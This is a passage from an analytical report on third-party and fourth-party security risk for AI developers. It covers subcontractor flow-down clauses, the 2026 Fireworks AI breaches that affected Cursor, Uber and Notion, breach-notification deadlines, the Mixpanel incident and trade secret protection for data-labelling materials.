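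It also doesn't show that the other 65.8% are safe. Orca Security, whose software examines customers' cloud systems from within, found a known flaw at 81.2% of companies running AI software packages, according to Help Net Security's *99.9% of fixable AI vulnerabilities remain unpatched* (2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Orca studied different companies and also counted less serious flaws, but a scan from within can reveal software that an outside scan doesn't reach.

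Black Kite also looked for employees' logins in data that malware had stolen within the past 90 days. It found logins from 6.8% of all the companies and 13.9% of data and labelling firms. The higher rate could mean that data and labelling firms are careless, or only that they employ more people. The rate was 1.7% among companies with ten or fewer employees and 47.3% among those with 251 to 1,000.

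Larger companies may have a lower risk of stolen logins per employee. If the small companies had five employees each, and every employee had the same independent risk of a stolen login, about 82% of companies with 500 employees would have at least one. Black Kite has not calculated rates per employee, so this evidence doesn't give a developer a reason to choose a ten-person vendor over a 500-person one.

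Outside scans can be especially helpful when somebody discovers a flaw in a product that many vendors use. Black Kite found 93 AI companies with a flaw in n8n that attackers were already exploiting. n8n connects AI models to other software and stores the passwords for those connections. A developer with 500 vendors could check such a list for its own vendors and ask them whether they had installed the fix and changed the stored passwords, without waiting for the next annual questionnaire.

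## Passing security duties down to subcontractors

A developer that finds a security flaw at a vendor can use their contract to ask for a repair, but it usually can't do the same with the vendor's subcontractors, because a contract binds only the companies that sign it. Suppose Larkfield's transcription company types up its doctors' dictated comments, some of which quote users' medical conversations. If the transcription company left the recordings on an open server, the developer could complain only to Larkfield. The developer might try to sue the transcription company for negligence, but courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant.

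A flow-down clause partly closes this gap. It requires Larkfield to put the developer's security terms into its contract with the transcription company, and usually to make that company do the same with its own subcontractors. The developer can enforce the subcontract only if the subcontract gives it the right to, as English law has allowed since 1999. Otherwise the developer has to rely on Larkfield to enforce it, and Larkfield may not want to sue a company whose work it needs.

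### Three wordings

OpenAI requires its vendors to sign written agreements with their subcontractors, with safeguards "at least as stringent" as its own. Vendors must also assess each subcontractor's security before hiring it and regularly afterwards. If Larkfield had agreed to this, it could probably get a small transcription company to sign. Its cloud host would be harder to persuade, because cloud companies sell to small customers on standard terms. The host might patch flaws faster than OpenAI demands but refuse to promise to report a breach within 48 hours. Larkfield would then have to find another host, ask for an exception, or break the clause from the first day.

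Under Article 28(4) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company that handles personal data on a customer's instructions must bind its subcontractors to the same data protection obligations it accepted from the customer. European regulators take this to mean the same in substance, so the two contracts needn't match word for word. The rule would cover users' conversations but not a grading guide that contains no personal data.

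US defence contracts leave much less room for interpretation. The clause DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a contractor to copy it into any subcontract that involves protected defence information, changing only the names of the parties. The copied text includes this same requirement, so identical wording should reach every tier of subcontractor. Subcontractors must also report cyber incidents directly to the Defense Department, which has since added checks on their compliance through its CMMC programme.

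A lawyer can check in minutes whether a subcontractor's terms are identical to the original, but two lawyers may disagree about whether different terms are "at least as stringent". Copied terms can also suit the subcontractor's work badly. OpenAI's video surveillance rule, for example, would be a poor fit for typists who work from home. A small subcontractor might sign such terms anyway to get the work.

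### Who chooses the subcontractor, and who pays

A flow-down clause gives the customer no say in whom the vendor hires. Contracts deal with that through separate terms, which would have quite different effects when Larkfield wants to bring in the transcription company:

| Term | What happens |
|---|---|
| Prior consent | Larkfield must wait until the developer agrees |
| Right to object | Larkfield gives notice, perhaps 30 days, and goes ahead unless the developer objects |
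| List of subprocessors | Larkfield adds the company to a list, and the developer finds out if somebody reads it |
| Liability for subcontractors | Larkfield pays for the company's failures as if they were its own |

A subprocessor is a subcontractor that handles personal data. The GDPR lets a customer either approve each one or give general permission. With general permission, the vendor must still tell the customer about any change and give it a chance to object, so updating a list without notifying the customer is not enough.

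Prior consent gives the customer the most control, but a vendor with thousands of customers can't wait for all of them to approve a new email provider. Such vendors tend to offer a right to object instead. If a customer objects, the vendor may be unable to run a separate version of its service for that customer, whose only option under the contract may be to leave.

OpenAI's general security terms give it no right to approve or reject a vendor's subcontractors, although its individual agreements might. When OpenAI asks, a vendor must name every critical sub-supplier and its country of origin. The vendor must also give OpenAI advance notice of any material change to its outside dependencies that could reasonably affect the security of OpenAI's data. That notice would let OpenAI raise a concern before the transcription company started work, but only if Larkfield recognised the change as material.

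Making a vendor liable for its subcontractors gives it a reason to choose them carefully, though it doesn't directly prevent failures. Under Article 28(4), the original vendor remains fully liable to the customer when a subcontractor fails to meet its data protection obligations. OpenAI's reimbursement clause is narrower because it applies only if the vendor itself breached the terms, even when the incident happens on a subprocessor's systems. Larkfield could argue that it did everything OpenAI asked by vetting the transcription company and signing strict terms with it. OpenAI could reply that its terms count subcontractors as the vendor's personnel, which would make some of the transcription company's failures Larkfield's own.

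A bankrupt vendor can't pay or pass on instructions. The European Commission's standard clauses for these contracts therefore require a term in the subcontract that applies if the vendor disappears or becomes insolvent. It lets the customer end the subcontract and tell the subcontractor to return or erase the data.

### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose each company in a chain has a 90% chance of both passing the clause on and obeying it, whatever the others do. The chance that all three companies in a three-company chain do both is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If a vendor has five separate chains of this length, the chance that every company in all five does both is about 21%.

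The 90% figure is invented, and each company's odds probably depend on the others', because careful vendors tend to hire careful subcontractors. That would raise the 73%, though never above 90%. Larkfield could also improve the odds by asking the transcription company for a copy of each contract it signs with subcontractors.

Even with perfect clauses, a developer with many fourth parties can still face a high chance that at least one is breached. Suppose it has 200, each with a 2% chance of a breach this year, and the breaches are independent. The chance that none is breached is 0.98 to the power of 200, or just under 2%. At least one breach is therefore about 98% likely, and the average number of breaches would be four.

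Most of those breaches might not touch the developer's data. If one in ten did, the chance of at least one such breach would be about 33%. If flow-down clauses halved every company's risk, the chance of at least one breach somewhere would fall only from 98% to 87%, but the expected number would fall from four to two. That reduction could easily justify the legal work. The developer would still have to assume that some fourth party will have a breach, and limit what each fourth party could expose.

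### The Fireworks breaches

Fireworks AI, which hosts and trains AI models for other companies, had two breaches in October 2026. On October 6 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. The intruder reached the settings of some customers' evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys and tokens for other services (David, 2026, *Fireworks AI Breach*). Fireworks later found that the intruder had also reached billing information and, for a small number of accounts, datasets and incomplete model weights. By mid-November it had not explained how the intruder got the credentials.

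The other breach came through a fourth party, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked the provider on October 23. The next day they went through it to Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the breach involved tens of thousands of files (*Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, Claims Journal, 2026).

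Fireworks' customers had no contract with that cloud provider for hosting Fireworks' machines. Lawyers write flow-down clauses for this situation, but it is hard to say whether one would have helped. Fireworks may already have had strict terms with the provider, and nobody has publicly explained how the criminals got in. If they used a flaw nobody knew about, the provider could have been breached despite obeying every clause.

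One of OpenAI's requirements for vendors might have helped more. Vendors must keep OpenAI's data only in production systems, which run the live service, and separate those systems from all others. If Fireworks had followed such a rule for all its customers, its development machines would have held none of their data, although the criminals might still have used those machines to reach the systems that held it.

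### From one key to a malicious extension

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was a Fireworks customer. It kept records of coding sessions in a storage bucket (a folder in the cloud) and gave Fireworks a key to read them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* says that Fireworks exposed the key, but not in which incident. It may well have been the first breach, which exposed keys that customers had stored with Fireworks. However, the attack on Cursor's users came on October 29, after both breaches, so the timing doesn't show which one exposed the key. David found no public statement confirming that a single intrusion caused the losses at Cursor, Uber and Notion, another Fireworks customer.

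Cursor describes what the attacker did with the key:

1. The attacker copied session records from the bucket. They were mostly from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, so Cursor was allowed to train models on them.
2. A small number of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor uses internally.
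3. Those tools held archived source code, customer support messages, and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.
4. The attacker used a credential from an internal system to place malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, an add-on for code editors, in the cache from which Cursor serves extensions.

At most 5,000 users received a malicious copy of an extension during the roughly 11 hours it was available. The copy sent details of the user's computer to the attacker and tried to set up a hidden way to log in. Cursor's *Security notice* says this attempt usually failed because it needed administrator rights, which the extension did not have on most computers. Anthropic had not published the copy, and it never appeared in the public library from which Cursor takes its extensions.

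The key that Cursor gave Fireworks could read the bucket but not change it. That restriction did not help, because the bucket contained other keys. Anyone deciding how much access to give a vendor therefore has to consider what the data contains as well as which folder the vendor can open.

### Why Uber's alerts did not fire

Uber's notice to regulators describes a breach at an unnamed service provider. TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), and *Uber Driver Data Exposed in Fireworks AI Breach* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Uber has confirmed this. The intruder used the provider's credentials on October 7. The provider notified Uber on October 9, and Uber cut its data connections to it. Four days later, Uber's investigation found that the intruder had accessed personal information.

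According to Uber's account in CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026), the intruder opened a cloud storage area that Uber had created for the provider's work and took data from images of driving licences, including names, home addresses and dates of birth. Uber says its security systems raised no alert because the credentials were valid.

This is a reasonable explanation of why the login looked normal, but a valid login can still be suspicious. Uber could have set an alert for logins from an unfamiliar network or for an unusual number of downloads. The first might have failed because the intruder may have connected through Fireworks' own network, and the second because a vendor whose job is to process licences might read thousands of them on an ordinary day.

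No flow-down clause would have improved those alerts. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* reports that Uber's own cloud security team managed the storage area under Uber's own procedures. CyberSec24 reports that the stolen credentials opened none of Uber's other systems, so Uber did limit the damage in that respect. The losses at Uber seem to have ended with the licences, while at Cursor the first bucket led to much more.

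### What a clause could have changed

The Cursor case is the most useful for comparing contract terms against limits on access, because Cursor has described each step. The right-hand column lists measures that Cursor could have taken without Fireworks' help.

| Link in the chain | What a contract clause could have done | What narrower access could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks exposes Cursor's key | Required Fireworks to protect the key and report its loss quickly | Made the key work only from Fireworks' network |
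| The key opens records from 2025 | Required Fireworks to say when it no longer needed them | Removed old records from the bucket |
| The records contain credentials | Very little | Found and removed credentials before sharing |
| The credentials open internal tools | Nothing | Made them expire, or work only from Cursor's network |
| Another credential opens the extension cache | Nothing | Kept that credential out of the internal system |

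A contract clause could have made a real difference only at the start of the chain. Every later link involved data that Cursor stored or systems that it ran, as Cursor accepts in its own account. Even at the start, a clause's effect is uncertain, because we don't know how Fireworks lost the key or what its contract with Cursor required. Cursor has since restricted, where possible, the networks from which its service providers' credentials work, extended its scans for stray credentials, and stopped using Fireworks to run models.

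A restriction to Fireworks' network would not have stopped an attacker who was already inside it. An expiring key helps only if it expires before a thief uses it, and copying a bucket can take minutes. Removing credentials from the records would probably have been the most reliable measure, because it works however the thief got in. But scanners can miss a password that looks like ordinary text.

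Contract clauses are more useful where the customer cannot set the limits itself. Fireworks' customers could not configure the cloud provider's systems or separate Fireworks' development machines from its live service. They could only send Fireworks less data or require Fireworks to do both. A clause that names a specific limit, such as keeping customer data off development machines, would be easier to check than one that asks for "stringent" safeguards.

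### Vendors that many customers share

Fireworks has more than 10,000 customers, so one break-in there can affect many companies at once. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify how its customers were using AI. Fireworks told Notion about the problem only in November. The attackers took chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, and most of the transcripts could not be traced to a particular customer.

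For a company that keeps its notes in Notion, Notion is the vendor and Fireworks, which Notion uses to classify chats, is a fourth party. If the thieves took the transcripts in the second October breach, they came in one tier further down, through the cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' research machines. Few of Notion's customers would have thought to ask about that provider.

According to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), Fireworks also says that its service for running models keeps no prompts or answers by default, and that the company has no evidence of theft from that service. This and Notion's account could both be true, because Notion's classification work may have involved stored files. A customer that had read only about the default might have thought that Fireworks kept nothing.

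Shared vendors also change the earlier calculation. Suppose the developer's 200 fourth parties are 50 companies, each serving four of its vendors. With the same 2% risk per company, the chance of at least one breach in a year falls from 98% to about 64%. But each breach now affects four vendors at once, so the expected number of affected relationships is still four a year. The developer would have more years without a breach, but also some much worse years in which several vendors need replacing or investigating in the same week.

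Sharing a host can sometimes be an advantage. A large host can pay for a security team that none of its small customers could afford, and a 2% risk at one good host may be better than a 5% risk at each of four poor ones. But a host that stores thousands of customers' data and keys is also a more attractive target.

### Why fourth parties are hard to map

A developer can discover that its vendors share a subcontractor only if it knows who the subcontractors are. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in October 2024 that customers should have the identity of every processor and subprocessor of their personal data readily available, all the way down the chain. This is hard even for a company with few vendors. If a developer has 500 vendors and each has 20 subcontractors, the list of those subcontractors has 10,000 entries. If each vendor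 changes two subcontractors a year, the developer has to process about four changes every working day.

Vendors may not have good lists of their own subcontractors. An engineer at Larkfield, for example, could sign up for a transcription service with a credit card and tell nobody. Some vendors also keep their subcontractors secret, because their contracts with them require it or because a customer might buy directly from the subcontractor.

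A subcontractor's name on a list also reveals little about what it does for the vendor. "Cloud hosting" could mean that a provider stores the developer's data, or that it runs the vendor's public website. Neither Greig nor Claims Journal names the cloud provider in the second Fireworks breach, so their readers can't tell whether other vendors use it too.

Some dependencies, such as the free version of LiteLLM, have no negotiated contract that could include a security duty. Open-source licences generally disclaim responsibility for faults, so there may be nobody to sign a flow-down clause. OpenAI covers some of this risk by requiring vendors to scan the third-party components in their software for known flaws. Such a scan wouldn't catch a malicious version in its first hour, before anyone had reported it.

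A full map is therefore probably out of reach for most developers, but a partial one can be made with little work. For a top-tier vendor such as Larkfield, the developer can trace one file after it leaves its own systems and ask which companies store it, which can open it and which hold a key that would let them open it. The developer would probably find out about the transcription company within an hour, because someone at Larkfield would have to explain where the doctors' recordings go.

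## Breach-notification deadlines and the duty to cooperate

Even a developer that knows which companies hold its data usually learns of a breach at one of them only when that company reports it. Contracts therefore set a deadline for the vendor's report, and many also require the vendor to help with the investigation.

### OpenAI's 48-hour clause

OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* give vendors 48 hours to report a security incident in writing. How strict this deadline is depends on what counts as an incident and when the 48 hours start.

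An incident includes any actual or suspected unauthorised access to OpenAI's data on the systems of the vendor or its subprocessors. The data covers everything the vendor received from OpenAI or collected for it, so a stolen grading guide counts as well as a stolen list of users. The standard terms in the *Data Processing Addendum* of Mixpanel, the analytics vendor that OpenAI dropped in 2025, are much narrower. They require Mixpanel to give notice "without undue delay" but set no deadline in hours, and they cover only actual breaches of personal information.

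Suppose an engineer at Larkfield gets an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday that the company's exempt service account has logged in from an unfamiliar address. On Monday she finds that no colleague was responsible, and on Thursday she finds that an intruder copied users' medical conversations. Under OpenAI's clause the 48 hours probably start on Friday, so the notice is due on Sunday evening, but under Mixpanel's terms Larkfield might not have to give notice until Thursday.

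OpenAI does not define when a company becomes aware of an incident, so Larkfield could argue that one engineer's knowledge isn't the company's, or that an odd login is not yet grounds for suspicion. A customer could prevent these arguments by starting the clock when any member of staff first has reason to suspect a breach. But Larkfield has 4,000 doctors logging in from home, so odd logins would trigger many notices, and the customer would soon stop reading them.

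A notification deadline that starts when a vendor becomes aware of a breach also gives the vendor a reason not to look for intruders. OpenAI tries to counter this by requiring vendors to monitor their systems continuously and act promptly on alerts.

The notice must include, where possible, the details OpenAI needs for its own reports under data protection law. In Europe, these are roughly what happened, how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about them. Those details are little use after the theft of a grading guide, and they leave out what a security team would ask first, such as whether the intruder still has access and which keys to revoke.

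Under the clause, OpenAI alone controls the timing, content and manner of notices. This probably covers letters to OpenAI's users, but whether it covers the vendor's own blog post is less clear. A vendor with thousands of customers could hardly let each of them edit its public statement, and may have legal duties to its own staff that OpenAI cannot waive.

### How the hours add up

If somebody breaks into Larkfield's transcription company, that company may have 48 hours to tell Larkfield, which then has 48 hours to tell the developer. European law gives the developer another 72 hours to notify the regulator. Even if everyone meets their deadlines, the developer could hear about the breach 96 hours after the transcription company learns of it, and the regulator a week after.

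Other terms can make the wait longer. In a 2025 version of its *Incident & Breach* page, Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring AI applications, promised to notify customers within 72 hours. If a subcontractor had those terms, the developer might wait 120 hours. The 2024 text of Google Cloud's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* requires a customer that handles data on someone else's behalf to forward Google's incident notices promptly, but it sets no deadline in hours.

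The developer could avoid most of the delay by having the subcontract require the transcription company to notify Larkfield and the developer at the same time. But the transcription company would then need to know whose data it holds, and Larkfield may prefer to keep its customers' names private.

Slow detection can delay notice far more than slow reporting. If the transcription company takes 30 days to notice the intruder, the developer may not learn of the breach for 34 days. Cutting both 48-hour deadlines to 24 hours would save two days, while halving the detection time would save 15.

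### The developer's own legal deadlines

A vendor's breach notice can start legal deadlines for the developer. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the other rules below already apply.

| Rule | Deadline | Would a vendor's breach trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | 72 hours after the developer becomes aware | Yes, if it involves personal data that the law covers, unless a risk to people is unlikely |
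| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Only at a company that reports to the SEC, and only if the incident would matter to investors |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Very rarely |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Very rarely |
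| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Probably, if someone steals the weights of a model that the code covers |

European regulators consider a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A company that hears a rumour may therefore investigate briefly before the 72-hour notification period begins. But if a vendor tells its customer about a breach, the regulators' guidance treats the customer as aware immediately. Critics object that this lets the vendor decide whether there has been a breach and denies the customer time to check.

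The developer can report in stages. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* warns that companies probably cannot delay the first report until they have fully assessed the risk. The European Commission has proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the proposal was still awaiting a committee decision in August. Hickman, a lawyer quoted in White & Case (2026), expects the extra day to make very little difference to most companies because first reports contain few details anyway.

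The SEC's four days start when the company decides the incident is material, though it may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at a vendor can require disclosure. According to the training organisation SANS, for instance, the computer accessory maker Logitech told the SEC about a data theft that it believes began with a flaw in another company's software.

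California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents". Theft of a model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's amended act closely follows California's but sets a shorter deadline. The EU code also covers serious thefts of weights in which nobody is hurt, but it is voluntary and its incident rules apply only to the most capable models. California's law would not have required a report of the October breaches at Fireworks unless they led to an injury, even though the intruder reached incomplete model weights.

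In the United States, a vendor breach probably most often triggers the states' ordinary personal-data laws. Since January 2026, for example, California has given companies 30 days to notify affected residents.

None of these rules on personal data or AI safety would apply if a thief took only Larkfield's copy of the grading guide. The developer might have to tell investors about a material loss, but its contract with Larkfield may be the only thing that requires anyone to tell the developer about the theft.

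### Mixpanel's alert to OpenAI

Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company discovered the attack on November 8, 2025. The attackers had used a deceptive text message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025). OpenAI says Mixpanel discovered the attack on November 9, and that the attackers exported a dataset containing details of OpenAI's users.

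Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating. OpenAI has not published the date of this alert, but *OpenAI Discloses Mixpanel Hack, Highlighting Risks in Third-Party Data Security* (Willing, 2025) gives it as November 9. Mixpanel sent OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and was already notifying the people affected.

If Willing's date is right, Mixpanel would have easily met a 48-hour deadline. OpenAI still waited 16 days to see which users' details the attackers had. The details included names, email addresses and approximate locations, which the attackers could have used during those 16 days to write convincing phishing emails to users who had received no warning.

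OpenAI could have warned people sooner by writing to everyone whose details Mixpanel might hold, since it presumably knew what kinds of information it had sent there. That would have alarmed many people unnecessarily, and OpenAI may have judged the data too minor to justify it.

The dates also show how uncertain the start of Europe's 72-hour reporting period can be. If Mixpanel said on November 9 only that it was investigating, OpenAI could argue that it became aware of the breach when the dataset arrived, which would make its report due on November 28. Willing describes a fuller alert, in which Mixpanel said that an attacker had exported customer information. On that account, the period would have ended on November 12. OpenAI did not mention regulators in its announcement.

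### Fireworks' three messages to Notion

Notion (2026) has published a dated account of what Fireworks told it:

- **November 2:** In the evening, Fireworks says that malicious actors accessed a small set of data. Notion examines the data and finds artificial test material but nothing from customers.
- **November 3:** By morning, Notion has cut its connections to Fireworks.
- **November 4:** Notion deletes all its data from Fireworks' systems.
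- **November 6:** Fireworks says that the actors may have reached customer data after all.
- **November 8:** Fireworks confirms the final dataset, which turns out to contain chat transcripts.
- **November 9:** Notion contacts the affected customers.

The first notice was useful even though it was wrong about the most important fact. Notion disconnected from the vendor within a day and deleted its data two days before anyone told it that customers might be affected. If Notion had waited for an accurate notice, its data would have stayed longer with a vendor whose systems criminals had recently entered.

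The deletion probably didn't reduce what the thieves had already taken. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected the second breach on October 24 and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. Deleting data during an investigation can also destroy evidence, although Fireworks could still supply the affected dataset four days later.

An early notice can also falsely reassure customers. As David recounts, Fireworks said in its first bulletin in October that it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later it reported that the intruder had reached both in a limited number of accounts. H2O.ai, another AI vendor, detected strange file activity on January 29, 2025. In *Security Incident Update & Mitigation Measures* (2025), dated February 21, it told customers to disregard all its earlier updates, the latest of which was two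 days old.

Vendors can help by separating what they have ruled out from what they have not yet checked. Mixpanel told customers that if they had not heard from it directly, they "were not impacted". Notion was more careful, saying that it had not identified such customers' workspaces as affected and was still investigating. This distinction matters because a customer can be affected without being notified. Elastic, a search software company, received no notice that a 2025 breach at its vendor Salesloft Drift had affected it, but investigated anyway and found that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts.

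### Where the days went

The Mixpanel and Notion cases can be compared with the theft of Uber's driving-licence data. Reuters's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) gives the dates from Uber's notice.

| | Vendor's discovery to first notice | First notice to knowing what the intruder took | Knowing to telling people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel and OpenAI | About 1 day | 16 days | 1 day |
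| Fireworks and Notion | 9 or 27 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| Fireworks and Uber | 3 days | 4 days | 28 days |

Notion's first figure depends on which of the two October breaches exposed its data. Fireworks may also have taken time to find out that Notion was affected, so a long wait does not prove that Fireworks delayed telling Notion once it knew.

A 48-hour clause applies only to the first column. It would have made little difference to OpenAI, which spent most of the delay waiting for the dataset, or to Uber's drivers, because Uber knew about the theft for four weeks before the date on its notice. Preparing letters and checking addresses takes time, but Uber may also have taken 28 days because California allows 30.

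The middle column suggests that customers can confirm a theft sooner when the data is on their own systems. Uber could investigate its own storage area, so it confirmed the theft in four days. OpenAI had to wait for Mixpanel because its data was on Mixpanel's systems. Other differences between the cases, such as how much data each company had to examine, could also explain the gap.

### Logs, forensic reports and people to ask

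Duties to cooperate are meant to shorten that middle stage. OpenAI's vendors must give it logs on request and a written report after a data breach. The *Supplier Security Measures* do not expressly entitle OpenAI to an outside investigator's forensic report or to interviews with the vendor's engineers, though it might get some of this through its right to review records.

Under Mixpanel's standard terms, customers get a description of the incident and periodic updates. A customer that wants more may be able to commission an audit, but only once a calendar year, at its own expense and through an auditor that both companies choose. The auditor gets no access to Mixpanel's information systems, so it would have to rely on the records Mixpanel handed over. OpenAI may have negotiated better terms.

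Vendors' lawyers have good reasons for such limits. A forensic report may describe the vendor's mistakes in detail, and a customer that reads it may sue or claim reimbursement. In the United States, lawyers often hire the investigators themselves, hoping to keep the report confidential under the rules that protect preparation for a lawsuit. Sharing the report with customers can weaken that protection, and it can fail even if the report isn't shared. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give the report on its 2019 breach to people suing it, partly because the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

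Sharing logs may expose other customers' data or show an attacker how the vendor's defences work, and Mixpanel excludes both kinds of information from audits. The police may also ask a vendor to keep some facts confidential during an investigation.

A contract can avoid much of this conflict by asking for facts instead of the forensic report. Mixpanel reviewed the login, session and export records of the affected accounts. An extract from the export records could tell a customer which data left and when, without any opinion about whose fault it was. The developer could require Larkfield to provide the following within, say, five days of the first notice:

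- a list of the developer's files that the intruder opened or could have opened
- every key and password that was within the intruder's reach
- the internet addresses the intruder used, so that the developer can search its own logs for them
- the name of an engineer who can answer questions each day
- confirmation that Larkfield is preserving its logs

Larkfield may not be able to complete the first item in five days, especially if it kept poor logs. In that case, the clause should require a partial list and a date for the next one.

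The developer still has to investigate its own systems. Sharma makes this point in *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, about an attack in which OpenAI was the vendor. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of TanStack software packages, which affected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had compromised customer data. Sharma argues that business customers should treat that finding as a starting point, because OpenAI can describe what happened on its own systems but not on theirs.

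### Whether deadlines help

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of breaches under different contractual deadlines, so there is no good estimate of what a customer gains by insisting on 48 hours instead of 72. There is some evidence about laws that require companies to tell the public about breaches. Economists at Carnegie Mellon University estimated in 2011 that such laws in US states had reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. That effect is modest, and it measures the result of having a legal duty to notify at all, so it doesn't show whether faster notice helps more.

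The Uber case shows more clearly how a fast warning could prevent harm. Fireworks found somebody misusing its credentials on October 6, and the intruder used compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on October 7. If Fireworks had warned Uber on October 6, and Uber had disconnected at once, the drivers' details might have been safe. A 48-hour deadline would have been too long, since it would not have expired until October 8. Fireworks might not have known on October 6 that Uber was at risk, but it could have sent a one-line warning to every customer that had given it access to a storage area.

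A vendor contract may work better with two notification deadlines than with one. The first would be a few hours, for a short warning that lets the customer cut connections and change keys. The vendor should have to send it even before knowing what the intruder took. The second would be several days, for the list of affected files and people. Vendors may resist the first deadline because most such warnings would turn out to be false alarms. A false alarm might interrupt the developer's work for an afternoon, which is acceptable if the vendor holds medical conversations but not if it labels public photographs.

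Before any breach, a developer can also test whether the second deadline is realistic by asking Larkfield for a list of every file that one account opened in the past week. If Larkfield needs 16 days to produce the list, a five-day deadline in the contract will not make Larkfield produce it any faster during a real attack.

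## Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law

Even if Larkfield can list every stolen file within five days, the developer still has to stop other people from using them. Privacy law rarely covers a grading guide, so the developer has to rely on its contracts and on trade secret law to protect one. Courts treat information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The first such measure is usually a confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

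The developer hopes the agreement will deter Larkfield and its doctors from passing on what they learn. The agreement also gives the developer evidence that it tried to protect the information. If a doctor sells the guide to a rival despite her signed promise, the developer can still show that promise to the judge when it sues.

### What counts as a trade secret

The US definition of a trade secret is in section 1839(3) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2021). The EU definition is in a 2016 directive that member states have written into their own laws.

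| Element | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Type of information | Financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, in any form | Any information |
| Secrecy | Not generally known to people who could profit from it, and not easy for them to find out by proper means | Not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information, either as a whole or in its precise arrangement |
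| Value | Has actual or potential economic value because others don't know it | Has commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret |

Larkfield's copy of the grading guide could meet the first three tests even if every piece of medical advice in it came from a textbook. Rivals would not know which advice the developer had chosen or how many points each item was worth. The EU test expressly covers such arrangements, and the US definition lists compilations.

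The doctors' own expertise is not a trade secret. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a Ninth Circuit model jury instruction used in the western United States, distinguishes an employee's personal skills from facts she has learned, which can be trade secrets even if she has only memorised them. A doctor who has become good at spotting overconfident diagnoses can use that skill at her next job, but she can't disclose the developer's scoring rules there.

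Neither definition requires a signed agreement, so judges have to decide how much one matters.

### When courts found the measures adequate

In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a trade secret claim because Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any other user had to keep its software confidential. Turret Labs made software for scheduling air cargo and let Lufthansa's cargo business decide who could log in. It alleged that CargoSprint posed as a freight forwarder, got access and copied the program. Turret Labs kept its servers in monitored cages and required passwords, but the cages were largely irrelevant because anyone Lufthansa let in could see how the software worked and imitate it.

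The ruling does not bind later courts, though it cites similar decisions from other circuits. Its reasoning applies well to data labelling, where the doctors have to see the grading guide to use it.

The Seventh Circuit's *nClosures Inc. v. Block & Co., Inc* (2014) shows that one signed agreement may not be enough. nClosures designed metal cases for tablets, and Block signed a confidentiality agreement before manufacturing them. Block then developed a competing case, but the court refused to enforce the agreement because nClosures had done too little else to keep its designs confidential. nClosures had not asked its own outside designer, its earlier manufacturers or Block's individual engineers to sign anything, and it had not marked the drawings as confidential or stored them on a computer with limited access. One founder declared that the company had a policy of requiring agreements, but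 the policy did not help because the company had not followed it.

That was a contract claim under Illinois law, which enforces a confidentiality agreement only if reasonable efforts were made to keep the information secret. Courts elsewhere may be more willing to enforce the agreement as an ordinary contract, so a developer should check which state's law governs its vendor contract.

Trade secret owners have done better when they combined confidentiality agreements with practical limits on access. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), which the Seventh Circuit contrasted with nClosures' case, Rockwell kept its engineering drawings in a vault and marked them as proprietary, and the engineers and vendors who used them signed agreements. In *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), the owner encrypted its source code and required licensees to keep it confidential.

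| Case | Who had promised confidentiality | Practical limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret Labs | Nobody, as far as the complaint showed | Caged servers, passwords | Claim dismissed |
| nClosures | Block, but not the designer, earlier manufacturers or individual engineers | None that the court accepted | Agreement unenforceable |
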